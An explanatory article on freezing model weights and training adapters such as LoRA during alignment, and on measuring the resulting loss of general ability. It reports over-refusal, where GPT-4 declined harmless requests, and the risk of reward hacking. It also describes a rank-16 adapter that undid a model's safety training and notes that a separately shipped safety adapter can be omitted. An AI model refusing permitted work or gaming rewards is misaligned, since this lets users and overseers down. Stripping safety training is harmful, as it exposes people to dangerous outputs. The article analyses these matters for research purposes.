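# Freezing a Model's Weights During Alignment Training to Preserve Its General Abilities

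## What is frozen, what is trained, and what the alignment tax measures

Weight freezing means training a language model further without changing its existing weights, the numbers that make it up. The developer adds a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and trains only those. Researchers have proposed freezing as a remedy for the alignment tax, the loss of general ability (at mathematics or following instructions, for example) that can accompany training for safety or helpfulness. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, argued that such a tax matters in practice because it encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

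### The stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, most of them arranged in matrices. Pre-training sets their values. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Most of a model's knowledge and skill comes from this stage. But a pre-trained model only continues text and does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests, so developers train it again.

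The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same procedure to example answers. SFT on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals or safe replies is called refusal training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds judgements of quality. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Labellers then ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the rankings trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. In the last step an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The usual objective is

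maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that π and π₀ give to an answer, and averages it over the answers that π produces. It is zero when the models agree, and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. It restrains outputs, on the prompts used in training, and leaves the weights free to move. Freezing restrains the weights and puts no direct limit on outputs.

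Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known best solution to the objective above: multiply each probability under π₀ by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the total is one. Rearranged, that solution expresses the reward as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so pairs of answers are all the training needs. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ the loss is

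−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with π₀ as the point of comparison.

SFT, RLHF and DPO can each be done by full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or by training an adapter while the model's original weights stay frozen. The choice of objective therefore doesn't determine what to freeze.

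Any of these stages can cause forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on a new one. Keeping that performance is called retention. Neural-network researchers have described forgetting since at least 1989. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, and the loss function for a new task usually contains no term for the old ones, so nothing stops the optimiser from changing a weight that an old skill depends on.

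### The alignment tax

Later papers on the alignment tax commonly cite *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which described a "general concern" that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. Askell and colleagues placed a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations before each task, or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. They used neither RLHF nor refusal training in these tests. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse. The paper reported these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

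The definition is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

on a chosen set of general tests, so that a positive number is a loss and a negative one a gain.

The measured alignment tax depends on which model serves as the baseline. Sun and colleagues' formula uses the pre-trained model, but their experiments start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models already trained to follow instructions. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) likewise compares the model after RLHF with the instruction-tuned model it started from. Such figures exclude any abilities lost during the earlier instruction tuning. InstructGPT's losses, by contrast, are measured against GPT-3.

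Sun and colleagues' results for Llama on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, show the size of the effect. The instruct model scored 67.28. Safety SFT lowered the score to 57.12, and SFT followed by DPO lowered it to 43.25. The final model's alignment tax is therefore 24.03 points if measured from the instruct model, but 13.87 if measured from the SFT model.

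The choice of tests matters as much. The table gives the scores Sun and colleagues reported before and after safety SFT. MMLU tests broad knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GPQA tests difficult science questions.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Tax | Qwen before | Qwen after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.07 | 70.00 | 1.07 | 73.50 | 72.00 | 1.50 |
| GPQA | 22.90 | 24.58 | −1.68 | 34.18 | 34.18 | 0.00 |
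| IFEval | 67.28 | 57.12 | 10.16 | 64.33 | 57.30 | 7.03 |

Llama's alignment tax averages about 3.2 points across the three tests. When the average excludes IFEval, the same training appears to have improved the model slightly.

The measured tax also depends on when training stops and how the test is formatted. During RLHF, Lin and colleagues' model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense question answering improved and then declined, so a run stopped early could show a bonus on one test and a tax on another. Askell and colleagues found that the format they used for Lambada changed scores far more than their alignment prompt did. A reported tax of a point or two therefore means little unless the format stayed the same and repeated runs agree.

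### Adapters and LoRA

*Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for these methods, describes them generally as splitting the parameters into a frozen set Θ and a much smaller set Φ, and training only Φ. Φ may be entirely new, in which case every original weight stays unchanged, or it may consist of some of the existing weights, such as the constant terms added in each layer.

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues brought the word "adapter" into language processing with *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019). They inserted two small networks, called adapters, into each layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Each adapter compresses the d numbers passing through the layer into a smaller set of m numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result back to d numbers. A bypass then adds the original numbers back in. The weights that do the compressing and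 expanding start near zero, so the adapter at first passes its input through almost unchanged, and training begins from a model that behaves like the original. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the adapters averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and added parameters equal to 3.6% of the model for each task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, inserts no new layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a weight matrix W frozen and train a correction to it:

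W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix. At rank 1, the update measures how strongly the input points in one direction and adds a proportionate amount of one output direction. Rank 8 allows eight such pairings. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model's outputs initially match the starting model's exactly. The factor α/r scales the correction, so α = 16 and r = 8 would double BA. Hu and colleagues found that tuning α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, and that dividing by r reduces the need to search for new settings when the rank changes.

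Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 of its weights. At rank 8, only B and A are trained, and they hold 4,096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 together, about 0.4% of the number in the full matrix.

That percentage counts the parameters the optimiser can adjust, not how much the model changes. Multiplied out, BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it can alter every one of the 16.8 million entries in W. Rank limits the directions of the change but not its size, so a rank-8 update with large entries can move a model further than a full-rank update with tiny ones. The limit on directions also loosens as r grows. Hu and colleagues note that applying LoRA to all the matrices, with r as high as the matrices' own rank, roughly recovers the flexibility of full fine-tuning. A LoRA experiment is hard to interpret without its rank, scaling factor, learning rate and list of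 adapted matrices. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention layers, where the model relates words to one another.

The weights W are frozen during training, but not necessarily in the model that people use. After training, a developer can add the correction to W once, so that the model runs as fast as before. Subtracting the correction restores the original W.

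Hu and colleagues devised LoRA to save memory. Fully fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, while LoRA took 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 adapters on two attention matrices in each layer, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Similar savings motivated an early large comparison in alignment training, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). The Google team trained LoRA adapters for both the reward model and the language model, and judged them by performance on the trained tasks, memory use and speed.

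The claim that LoRA retains ability came later. Lin and colleagues were already testing it as a remedy for the alignment tax in 2023, and by 2025 retention had become a stock description of adapters in general. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), for example, says they adapt a model "without disrupting the pre-trained knowledge", but presents this as a consequence of the design and doesn't measure it. The idea is older for inserted modules. Houlsby and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their model had "perfect memory of previous tasks". This was true in their setting because each task had its own adapter, the shared weights never changed, and a user returning to an old task loaded the old adapter. An aligned chat model, however, uses the same adapter whether the user asks for something dangerous or for help with algebra. Freezing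 guarantees that the starting model can be recovered, but experiments are needed to show whether the adapted model still does algebra as well.

### Comparing methods at equal safety

Such experiments score each trained model on alignment and general ability, and the natural way to show both scores is a plot with alignment on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical. The starting model usually sits towards the upper left. Training moves it to the right and, where there is a tax, downwards. Repeating a method with different numbers of training steps or different learning rates gives a series of points. The trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto front, consists of the results that no other result beats on one axis without scoring lower on the other. A method improves on its rivals if its points lie above theirs at the same alignment score.

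Comparing single points can mislead, because a method that barely changes the model will always appear to preserve ability. In Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen, the model scored 57.30 on IFEval after ordinary SFT, and 61.74 after merging, which averaged the trained model's weights with the starting model's. But merging also lost more than half of the safety gain. On StrongREJECT, a test with harmful requests, scored here so that higher means safer, the starting model scored 44.83, the ordinary SFT model 90.48, and the merged model 66.65.

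A rough correction is to draw a straight line on the plot from the starting model to the SFT model. At the merged model's level of safety, the line gives an IFEval score of about 60.97, which the merged model beats by less than a point. Real training runs need not follow a straight line, so the proper test is to run SFT more gently until it reaches the same safety score and then compare. Lin and colleagues varied each method's settings in this way, with reward in place of safety, and found that the remedies they tried, including LoRA, lowered the reward as well as the tax.

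Even at equal safety, a lower score may not mean lost knowledge. Refusal training can produce over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, and most benchmarks give a declined answer no more credit than a wrong one. After safety SFT, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 3.33 to 0.79. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the model lost the facts or became less willing to state them. InstructGPT showed a mild form of this unwillingness. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the PPO-trained models leaned towards truthful but uninformative answers more than GPT-3 did. Sun and colleagues list the calibration of refusals as a possible cause of the tax, separate from interference between old and new skills.

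Evaluators can separate lost knowledge from over-refusal by counting refusals apart from errors, or by scoring multiple-choice questions on the probability the model gives to each option, so that it cannot decline. The distinction matters for freezing because fixed weights might protect knowledge without preventing over-refusal, which training examples can instil through an adapter just as they can through full fine-tuning.

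## How large the tax is in developers' own models, and where they use frozen weights

Developers who measured the alignment tax in their own models have reported anything from a loss of almost 18 points on one reading test to no loss at all. The best-known figures are for GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the figures reflect how models were trained in 2022 and 2023 rather than how they are trained today.

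### InstructGPT and the effect of size

The table shows how PPO changed GPT-3's scores on four of the benchmarks that Ouyang and colleagues used. In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph, including some that can't be answered from it. DROP combines reading with arithmetic, and in HellaSwag the model chooses which of several sentences best continues a text. All the prompts here were few-shot, meaning that several solved examples came before the question.

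| Test | GPT-3 (175B) | After PPO (175B) | Tax at 175B | Tax at 6B | Tax at 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 51.95 | 17.80 | 9.99 | 10.75 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 26.58 | 13.35 | 5.53 | 9.72 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 7.49 | 2.97 | 3.82 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The largest model's scores also fell on QuAC, which poses a series of questions about one paragraph (45.38 to 36.00), and on WSC, which has 104 questions about what a pronoun refers to (79.8% to 65.4%). Its score for classifying the sentiment of film reviews did not change. Its score on RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, rose from 61.4% to 71.1%, although the test has only 277 questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25.1% to 75.2% in the question-and-answer format.

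Part of the loss may come from a change in style. The scores for SQuADv2, DROP and translation depend on how closely an answer matches a reference text, so a correct answer in different or longer wording loses points. HellaSwag scores don't depend on the model's wording, because the evaluators compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed options. HellaSwag shows the smallest loss of the four, but it still shows some, so style can't explain all of the loss.

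Supervised fine-tuning did much less damage. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model scored 65.90 on SQuADv2 and 35.85 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3 on the latter. The difference between these scores and the PPO scores does not cleanly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because this SFT model had trained for 16 epochs (passes through the examples), whereas PPO started from a different model that had trained for two, with some pre-training text mixed in.

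The benchmark scores also don't show how much the losses mattered to users. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests to OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Benchmarks cover little of that writing and brainstorming.

In the table, the largest model has the highest tax on every test. Anthropic found the reverse in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless and averaged their accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and word prediction. The small models had what the paper calls "severe" taxes. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given only the question (zero-shot), and as well as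 before when also given solved examples. Both large models beat the same models without this training on every individual test except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

A gain that appears only when the prompt has no solved examples probably means the model has become better at understanding the task. Solved examples already show the task to a model without alignment training, so the training has less to add. Bai and colleagues gave a similar explanation when RLHF improved the programming of models already fine-tuned on code. They suggested that the models were probably following instructions better.

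The choice of tests only partly explains why size helped at Anthropic and not at OpenAI, since both groups used HellaSwag and got opposite results for their largest models. Their training also differed. OpenAI ran SFT before reinforcement learning, did not train for harmlessness, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of language model. It also tried only two learning rates at 175 billion parameters because of limited computing power, after a wider search on the smaller models. Any of these differences could have raised the tax on OpenAI's largest model, but neither group varied them one at a time.

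Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, and this applies to research on freezing too. Sun and colleagues' models have seven and eight billion parameters, fewer than the smaller of the two Anthropic models that showed no tax. Parameter counts are a poor guide to capability across generations, because newer small models are far more capable than those of 2022. Still, a remedy that works at eight billion parameters may address a loss that does not occur in much larger models.

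### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Subtracting the second score from the first gives an alignment tax of −0.3 points, which is in practice no change. The average could hide gains on some exams and losses on others, but it rules out a general collapse like InstructGPT's on reading tests.

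The same report describes a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. OpenAI checked the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the four options in a subset of MMLU questions. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

Exam scores depend only on which option the model ranks first, so they can stay the same while the model becomes far too confident in its answers. This overconfidence is a loss of ability for a user who wants to know when to check an answer, and a study of freezing that reports only accuracy would not detect it.

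GPT-4 also refused some harmless requests during development. An early version declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one warned about smoking and then listed places to look. OpenAI responded by changing the reward. It had GPT-4 grade answers against a written rubric, then rewarded the model in training for refusing harmful requests and answering requests known to be safe.

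### Figures from newer models

A loss related to poor calibration appears when a model gets many attempts at a problem. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares 14 pre-trained models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks, counting a task as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeds. For almost every pair, the raw loss starts near zero and grows with the number of attempts. Post-training can concentrate probability on a model's most likely answers, so later attempts mostly repeat earlier ones. The pre-trained model's answers are more varied, which gives it more chances to find a solution.

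There were exceptions on BFCL, a test of calling software tools, where the post-trained versions of three small models from the Ministral and Qwen families still beat the pre-trained versions, which got the format of the calls wrong. A second, calibrated version of the measure could rise or fall as attempts increased. Post-training covers much more than alignment, including practice at mathematics and tool use, so the result is only loosely an alignment tax. Outsiders can make such comparisons only where a developer releases both the pre-trained and finished models.

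The Chinese developer DeepSeek published stage-by-stage scores for five versions of its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The first version, R1-Zero, learned through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The other four are successive versions ending with R1, whose last stage of training added rewards for helpfulness and safety. In the table, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

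| Test | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | R1 | Change in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | +5.2 |
| MMLU | 88.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 | +0.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 | +1.5 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 66.9 | 63.7 | −3.2 |

Of the 21 scores that Guo and colleagues reported, 18 rose in the last stage. The only fall of more than 0.2 points was on Chinese SimpleQA. A general loss of factual knowledge probably did not cause it, since the score on the English version rose by 5.2 points in that stage. Over-refusal is a plausible cause because this stage used the safety rewards, but the score does not distinguish refusals from errors.

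R1 compares less favourably with R1-Zero, scoring 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 lower on the olympiad. Most of the loss had occurred by the first intermediate version, which was trained on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and scored 58.0 on the olympiad. Guo and colleagues attributed that version's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Later training recovered much, but not all, of the loss on both tests.

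The last stage also doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training, because it continued to reward correct mathematics and code. It used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. Longer training on those rewards risked reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without giving better answers. Reasoning practice in the same run could have offset any ability lost to the preference rewards.

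Guo and colleagues isolated one small tax when they trained R1 not to switch languages in the middle of its reasoning. They rewarded the model for the proportion of words in the target language. Experiments with and without this reward showed that it slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people found the result easier to read.

### How Apple uses adapters

Apple uses frozen weights in commercial products at large scale, but it did not rely on them for its main alignment training. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) describes two models, one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the user's device and a larger one that runs on servers. Both went through SFT and then RLHF, and the reinforcement learning updated every parameter. Apple reported that people clearly preferred the results, but it gave no general benchmark scores from before RLHF,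 so readers cannot calculate an alignment tax from its figures.

After aligning the shared model with full fine-tuning, Apple trains adapters on top of it for the features that users see, known together as Apple Intelligence. Adapter training can include some safety training too. When Apple extended the features to new languages, it first aligned the shared model in those languages and then included safety data in the training of the feature adapters. Apple also found that better general post-training of the shared model improved all the features, which suggests that an adapter depends heavily on the quality of the model it is added to.

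Apple's features can use different adapters, as in Houlsby and colleagues' arrangement, so any damage one adapter does affects only its own feature. A general safety adapter would stay on for every request, so the success of Apple's features is weak evidence that such an adapter would leave other abilities intact.

Apple also uses LoRA to repair damage from compression. To fit the smaller model on a device, Apple reduced most of its weights from 16 bits each to 2. It then froze the compressed weights and trained adapters on the original model's data mixture to compensate for the errors. Even with the adapters, the device model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU and from 85.1 to 82.3 on IFEval. The server model, which was compressed less severely, lost 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 1.1 on IFEval. Apple published no scores for the compressed models without their adapters, so how much the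 adapters helped is unknown.

The server version reverses the usual division between frozen and trainable parts. Before compressing the weights, Apple extracted the strongest components of each adapted matrix (the directions in which it changes its input most) and placed them in the adapter. It compressed only the remainder. The adapter began with some of the most important content of the original matrix, and training could change it, so the freeze did not protect the whole original model.

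App developers can also train rank-32 adapters to teach the on-device model new skills. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers must train a new adapter whenever Apple updates the model. Apple recommends training adapters for advanced uses, after a developer has thoroughly explored what the model can already do.

None of this shows whether freezing preserves ability better than full fine-tuning. Testing that would require training the same starting model twice on the same data, once with an adapter and once without, and Apple reported no such comparison. Storing a separate full copy of a 3-billion-parameter model for every feature would be impractical on a phone, so Apple had good reason to choose adapters whether or not they preserve ability better. Sidahmed and colleagues at Google used adapters for RLHF itself, but in a research comparison.

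Developers also choose which runs to publish. Ouyang and colleagues noticed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP in their first experiments, so they mixed pre-training text into the training of the final InstructGPT. They published the scores of both versions. If they had published only the second version's scores, readers would have seen a few-shot SQuADv2 result of 69.93 for the largest model, an apparent gain of 0.18 points over GPT-3, and would not have known about the earlier 17.80-point loss.

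## Why fixed weights might protect ability: the argument and its mathematical models

Adapters save memory and storage, but there is a separate argument that they also protect a model's abilities. Full fine-tuning can change weights that an old skill depends on but the new behaviour doesn't. An adapter leaves the original weights in place and adds a correction limited to a few directions in each matrix. If the new behaviour requires changes in only a few directions, the adapter can produce it while leaving most of the model's computation for mathematics or factual recall unchanged.

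Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, make this argument for safety training. They start from earlier research suggesting that one or a few directions in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given text) can control whether it refuses. They observed that full fine-tuning changes the weights in far more directions. They conjecture that the unnecessary changes disturb weights responsible for reasoning, and that a low-rank adapter does less damage because it can change the weights in only a few directions.

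The original weights W are preserved, but the model computes with W + BA, where BA is the low-rank update. A low rank limits how many directions the update can use, but not which ones training chooses or how large the update is. How many directions alignment needs probably depends on the kind of alignment. A chat model that already tells harmful requests from harmless ones may only need a stronger link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Training a model to write better essays and give better advice changes many behaviours at once, and the research on refusal gives no reason to think that a few directions would be enough.

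Rank also applies to each matrix separately. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's largest model has 48 layers, and their standard rank-1 adapter modified three matrices in each, so the complete update had 144 pairs of input and output directions.

### A rank-one update in two dimensions

A very small example shows what a limit on rank does and does not guarantee. Let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. A rank-one adapter has an input direction a, an output direction b and a strength s. It measures how far the input x points along a, and adds a proportionate amount of b:

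W′x = Wx + s(a·x)b

In this example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The table shows the output for three inputs, first without the adapter and then with it at two strengths.

| Input | No adapter | s = 0.5 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 6) |

The input (0, 1) is at right angles to a, so the adapter doesn't change its output at any strength. The input (1, 0) lies along a, and its output moves by 0.5 at the lower strength and by 5 at the higher, even though the update has rank one in both cases. Low rank therefore leaves the outputs for some inputs unchanged but doesn't limit how much the others can change.

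In a real model's matrix with 4,096 input dimensions, a rank-8 adapter doesn't change the output for any input at right angles to its eight input directions. This protected set has 4,088 dimensions, but few inputs lie exactly in it. A random input of length one has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction, so the adapter changes the output at least slightly for almost every input, and a strong enough adapter can turn a small component into a large change.

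The adapter's directions are not random, because each gradient step changes A by adding multiples of the activations that the fine-tuning examples produce. The adapter therefore comes to respond to whatever those examples have in common. If safety examples and algebra problems produce similar activations, the adapter will affect both. Some overlap is likely, since both kinds of prompt may be in English, use the same chat format and ask for an answer. A change in one layer also alters the input to all later layers, so even if an algebra problem's activations avoid the adapter's directions in layer 10, they may still reach layer 11 altered by the adapter's change in layer 3.

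Output stability, meaning that the model's answers stay close to the starting model's, depends on the size of the update as well as its rank. For a single matrix,

‖W′x − Wx‖ ≤ ‖BA‖ · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and ‖BA‖ is the largest factor by which the update (with any scaling included) can stretch an input. Freezing W puts no ceiling on ‖BA‖. Any ceiling comes from the learning rate, the number of steps, the scaling factor and weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the trained weights a little at every step. A developer can also add a KL penalty.

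A small adapter can change a model's behavior substantially, even undoing much of its safety training. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) added a rank-16 adapter to the frozen weights of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained it on data containing 5% unsafe examples. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.69% to 60.58%, while the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, stayed between 72% and 74%. The weights that had made the model refuse were unchanged, but with the adapter active, the model no longer refused reliably.

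### Removing an adapter or changing its strength

A developer who stores the adapter separately can restore the starting model exactly by running it without the adapter. If a safety update damages translation, for example, the developer can undo the update without retraining. Full fine-tuning is just as reversible if the developer keeps a copy of the old model, so the adapter's advantage here is that it takes far less storage.

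Turning the adapter off restores the model's old abilities, but also its old level of safety. The model with the adapter on has whatever mixture of the two training produced. If a developer publishes the weights with the adapter in a separate file, there is a further risk that a user who doesn't want the safety training can leave that file out.

An adapter can also run at intermediate strength. With LoRA, this means using W + λBA and choosing λ after training. Setting λ = 0.5 halves the change in every output in the two-dimensional example, but it does not necessarily do so in a complete language model, because the layers contain nonlinear functions and each layer receives the altered output of the previous one.

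Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this difficulty by mixing the model's final scores instead of its weights. They copy the model's bottom layer and set the last matrix in each of its two parts to zero, so that the copy at first passes its input straight through. They place the copy before the original layers, freeze those layers and train only the copy, which they call a layer adapter. When the finished model runs, it processes the text along two paths, one through the copy and one around it. Each path ends in a set of logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next word. The model then combines them:

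combined logits = λ · (adapted logits) + (1 − λ) · (starting logits)

At λ = 0 the mixture is the starting model, and at λ = 1 it is the fully adapted one. Values above 1 extend the change beyond what training produced. Suppose only two words are possible, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the adapted model gives 20% and 80%. At λ = 0.5 the mixture gives 50% each. At λ = 2 it gives about 1.5% and 98.5%, a stronger preference than either model has.

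The rule follows approximately from the RLHF objective. If the adapted model is the best solution for a KL penalty of weight β, the mixture approximates the best solution for a weight of β/λ, so λ = 2 roughly corresponds to halving the penalty's weight. The match is inexact because the exact solution is defined over whole answers, while the model mixes scores one word at a time.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four models, which they first trained by SFT on conversations and then by DPO on single-turn preference data. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and MT-Bench scores its replies to an opening question and a follow-up.

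| Setting | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (starting model) | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| λ = 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| λ = 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| λ = 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 |
| DPO with full fine-tuning | 45.5 | 8.21 | 7.80 |

Half strength improved all three scores. As λ rose further, the first-turn score kept improving, but the second-turn score fell well below the starting model's. Zhu and colleagues call this drop an alignment tax and attribute it to the preference data, which contained no follow-up questions.

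That explanation is incomplete, because full fine-tuning on the same data raised the second-turn score to 7.80. Going beyond λ = 1 can't fully explain the loss either, because an earlier method called DeRa scored 8.28 on the second turn at λ = 2, using the same formula to mix the logits of the starting model and the fully fine-tuned model. The layer adapter or its training settings probably contributed. The loss occurred in only one model, and the other three scored higher on the second turn than their starting models at every strength tested. In that one model, though, full fine-tuning preserved more of the ability than a method that kept every original weight frozen.

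Because the strength λ is adjustable, one training run gives a series of points on the plot of alignment against ability, and a developer can choose among them afterwards. Negative values of λ can be useful too. Zhu and colleagues trained a layer adapter to shorten a model's reasoning. Negative values made the 7-billion-parameter model reason for longer, and its average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by nearly 4%.

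The method runs two paths, which doubles the memory needed to store earlier text and slows down text generation. Mixing the paths early in the network would avoid some of this, but it sometimes made the model output only a string of exclamation marks, apparently because the average of two usable internal states isn't always usable.

### Rank and forgetting in a linear model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also use a mathematical model to explain when LoRA should protect an old ability. They replace the language model with a single matrix W that maps an input to an answer. A base task represents the ability to preserve, and a fine-tuning task represents safety. Each task's input combines a signal in that task's own subspace (a set of directions) with weak noise in all other directions. A matrix Θ maps the signal alone to the correct answer. Training starts from the matrix that solves the base task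 perfectly.

For either task, the average squared error works out as

L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖P⊥W‖²

Here s and σ are the sizes of the signal and the noise, P keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal's directions, P⊥ keeps the rest, and ‖·‖² sums the squares of a matrix's entries. The left-hand term measures errors on the signal, and the right-hand term measures how much the model responds to noise it should ignore. The correct answers have the same average squared size, C, in both tasks. A model that always answers zero therefore has a loss of C, which makes C a natural benchmark for a completely lost ability.

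The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The signals of the two tasks lie in orthogonal subspaces, so they have no direction in common.
- Each task has some noise, but the noise is very small compared with the other task's signal.
- Training continues until the loss can fall no further.
- For the last theorem only, every direction that the new task needs matters more to the fine-tuning loss than the old task's response to noise.

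Under these assumptions, full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but ends with a base loss of at least C, so the old ability is gone. This happens because the old weights respond to noise in the fine-tuning inputs. That response adds slightly to the fine-tuning loss, so training to convergence removes the response completely. A conflict between the two sets of answers isn't the cause, since the tasks share no signal direction.

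The paper's formula for gradient descent shows that this result depends heavily on training to convergence. Training corrects the weights along each direction at a rate that depends on the squared size of the inputs in that direction. If the fine-tuning signal is ten times as large as the noise, training learns the new task about 100 times as fast as it erases the old one. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the new task's weights, the old weights keep about 95.5% of their values, and the base loss is about 0.002C. In this model, full fine-tuning erases the old task completely only if it continues for many times longer than the new task requires, and developers usually stop sooner.

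For LoRA, the theorems use a quantity called intrinsic dimension, or stable rank. Any matrix acts along a set of separate directions, each with its own strength, or singular value. The intrinsic dimension is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. A matrix with four equally strong directions has an intrinsic dimension of 4. A matrix with strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1 also has rank 4, but its intrinsic dimension is only 1.03 because one direction is much stronger than the others.

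A theorem about learning sets a minimum on the rank. With an adapter of rank r,

fine-tuning loss ≥ C(1 − r / d_new)

where d_new is the intrinsic dimension of the new task, and the bound is zero if r exceeds it. A rank-1 adapter trained on a task of intrinsic dimension 4 leaves at least three quarters of the task unlearned.

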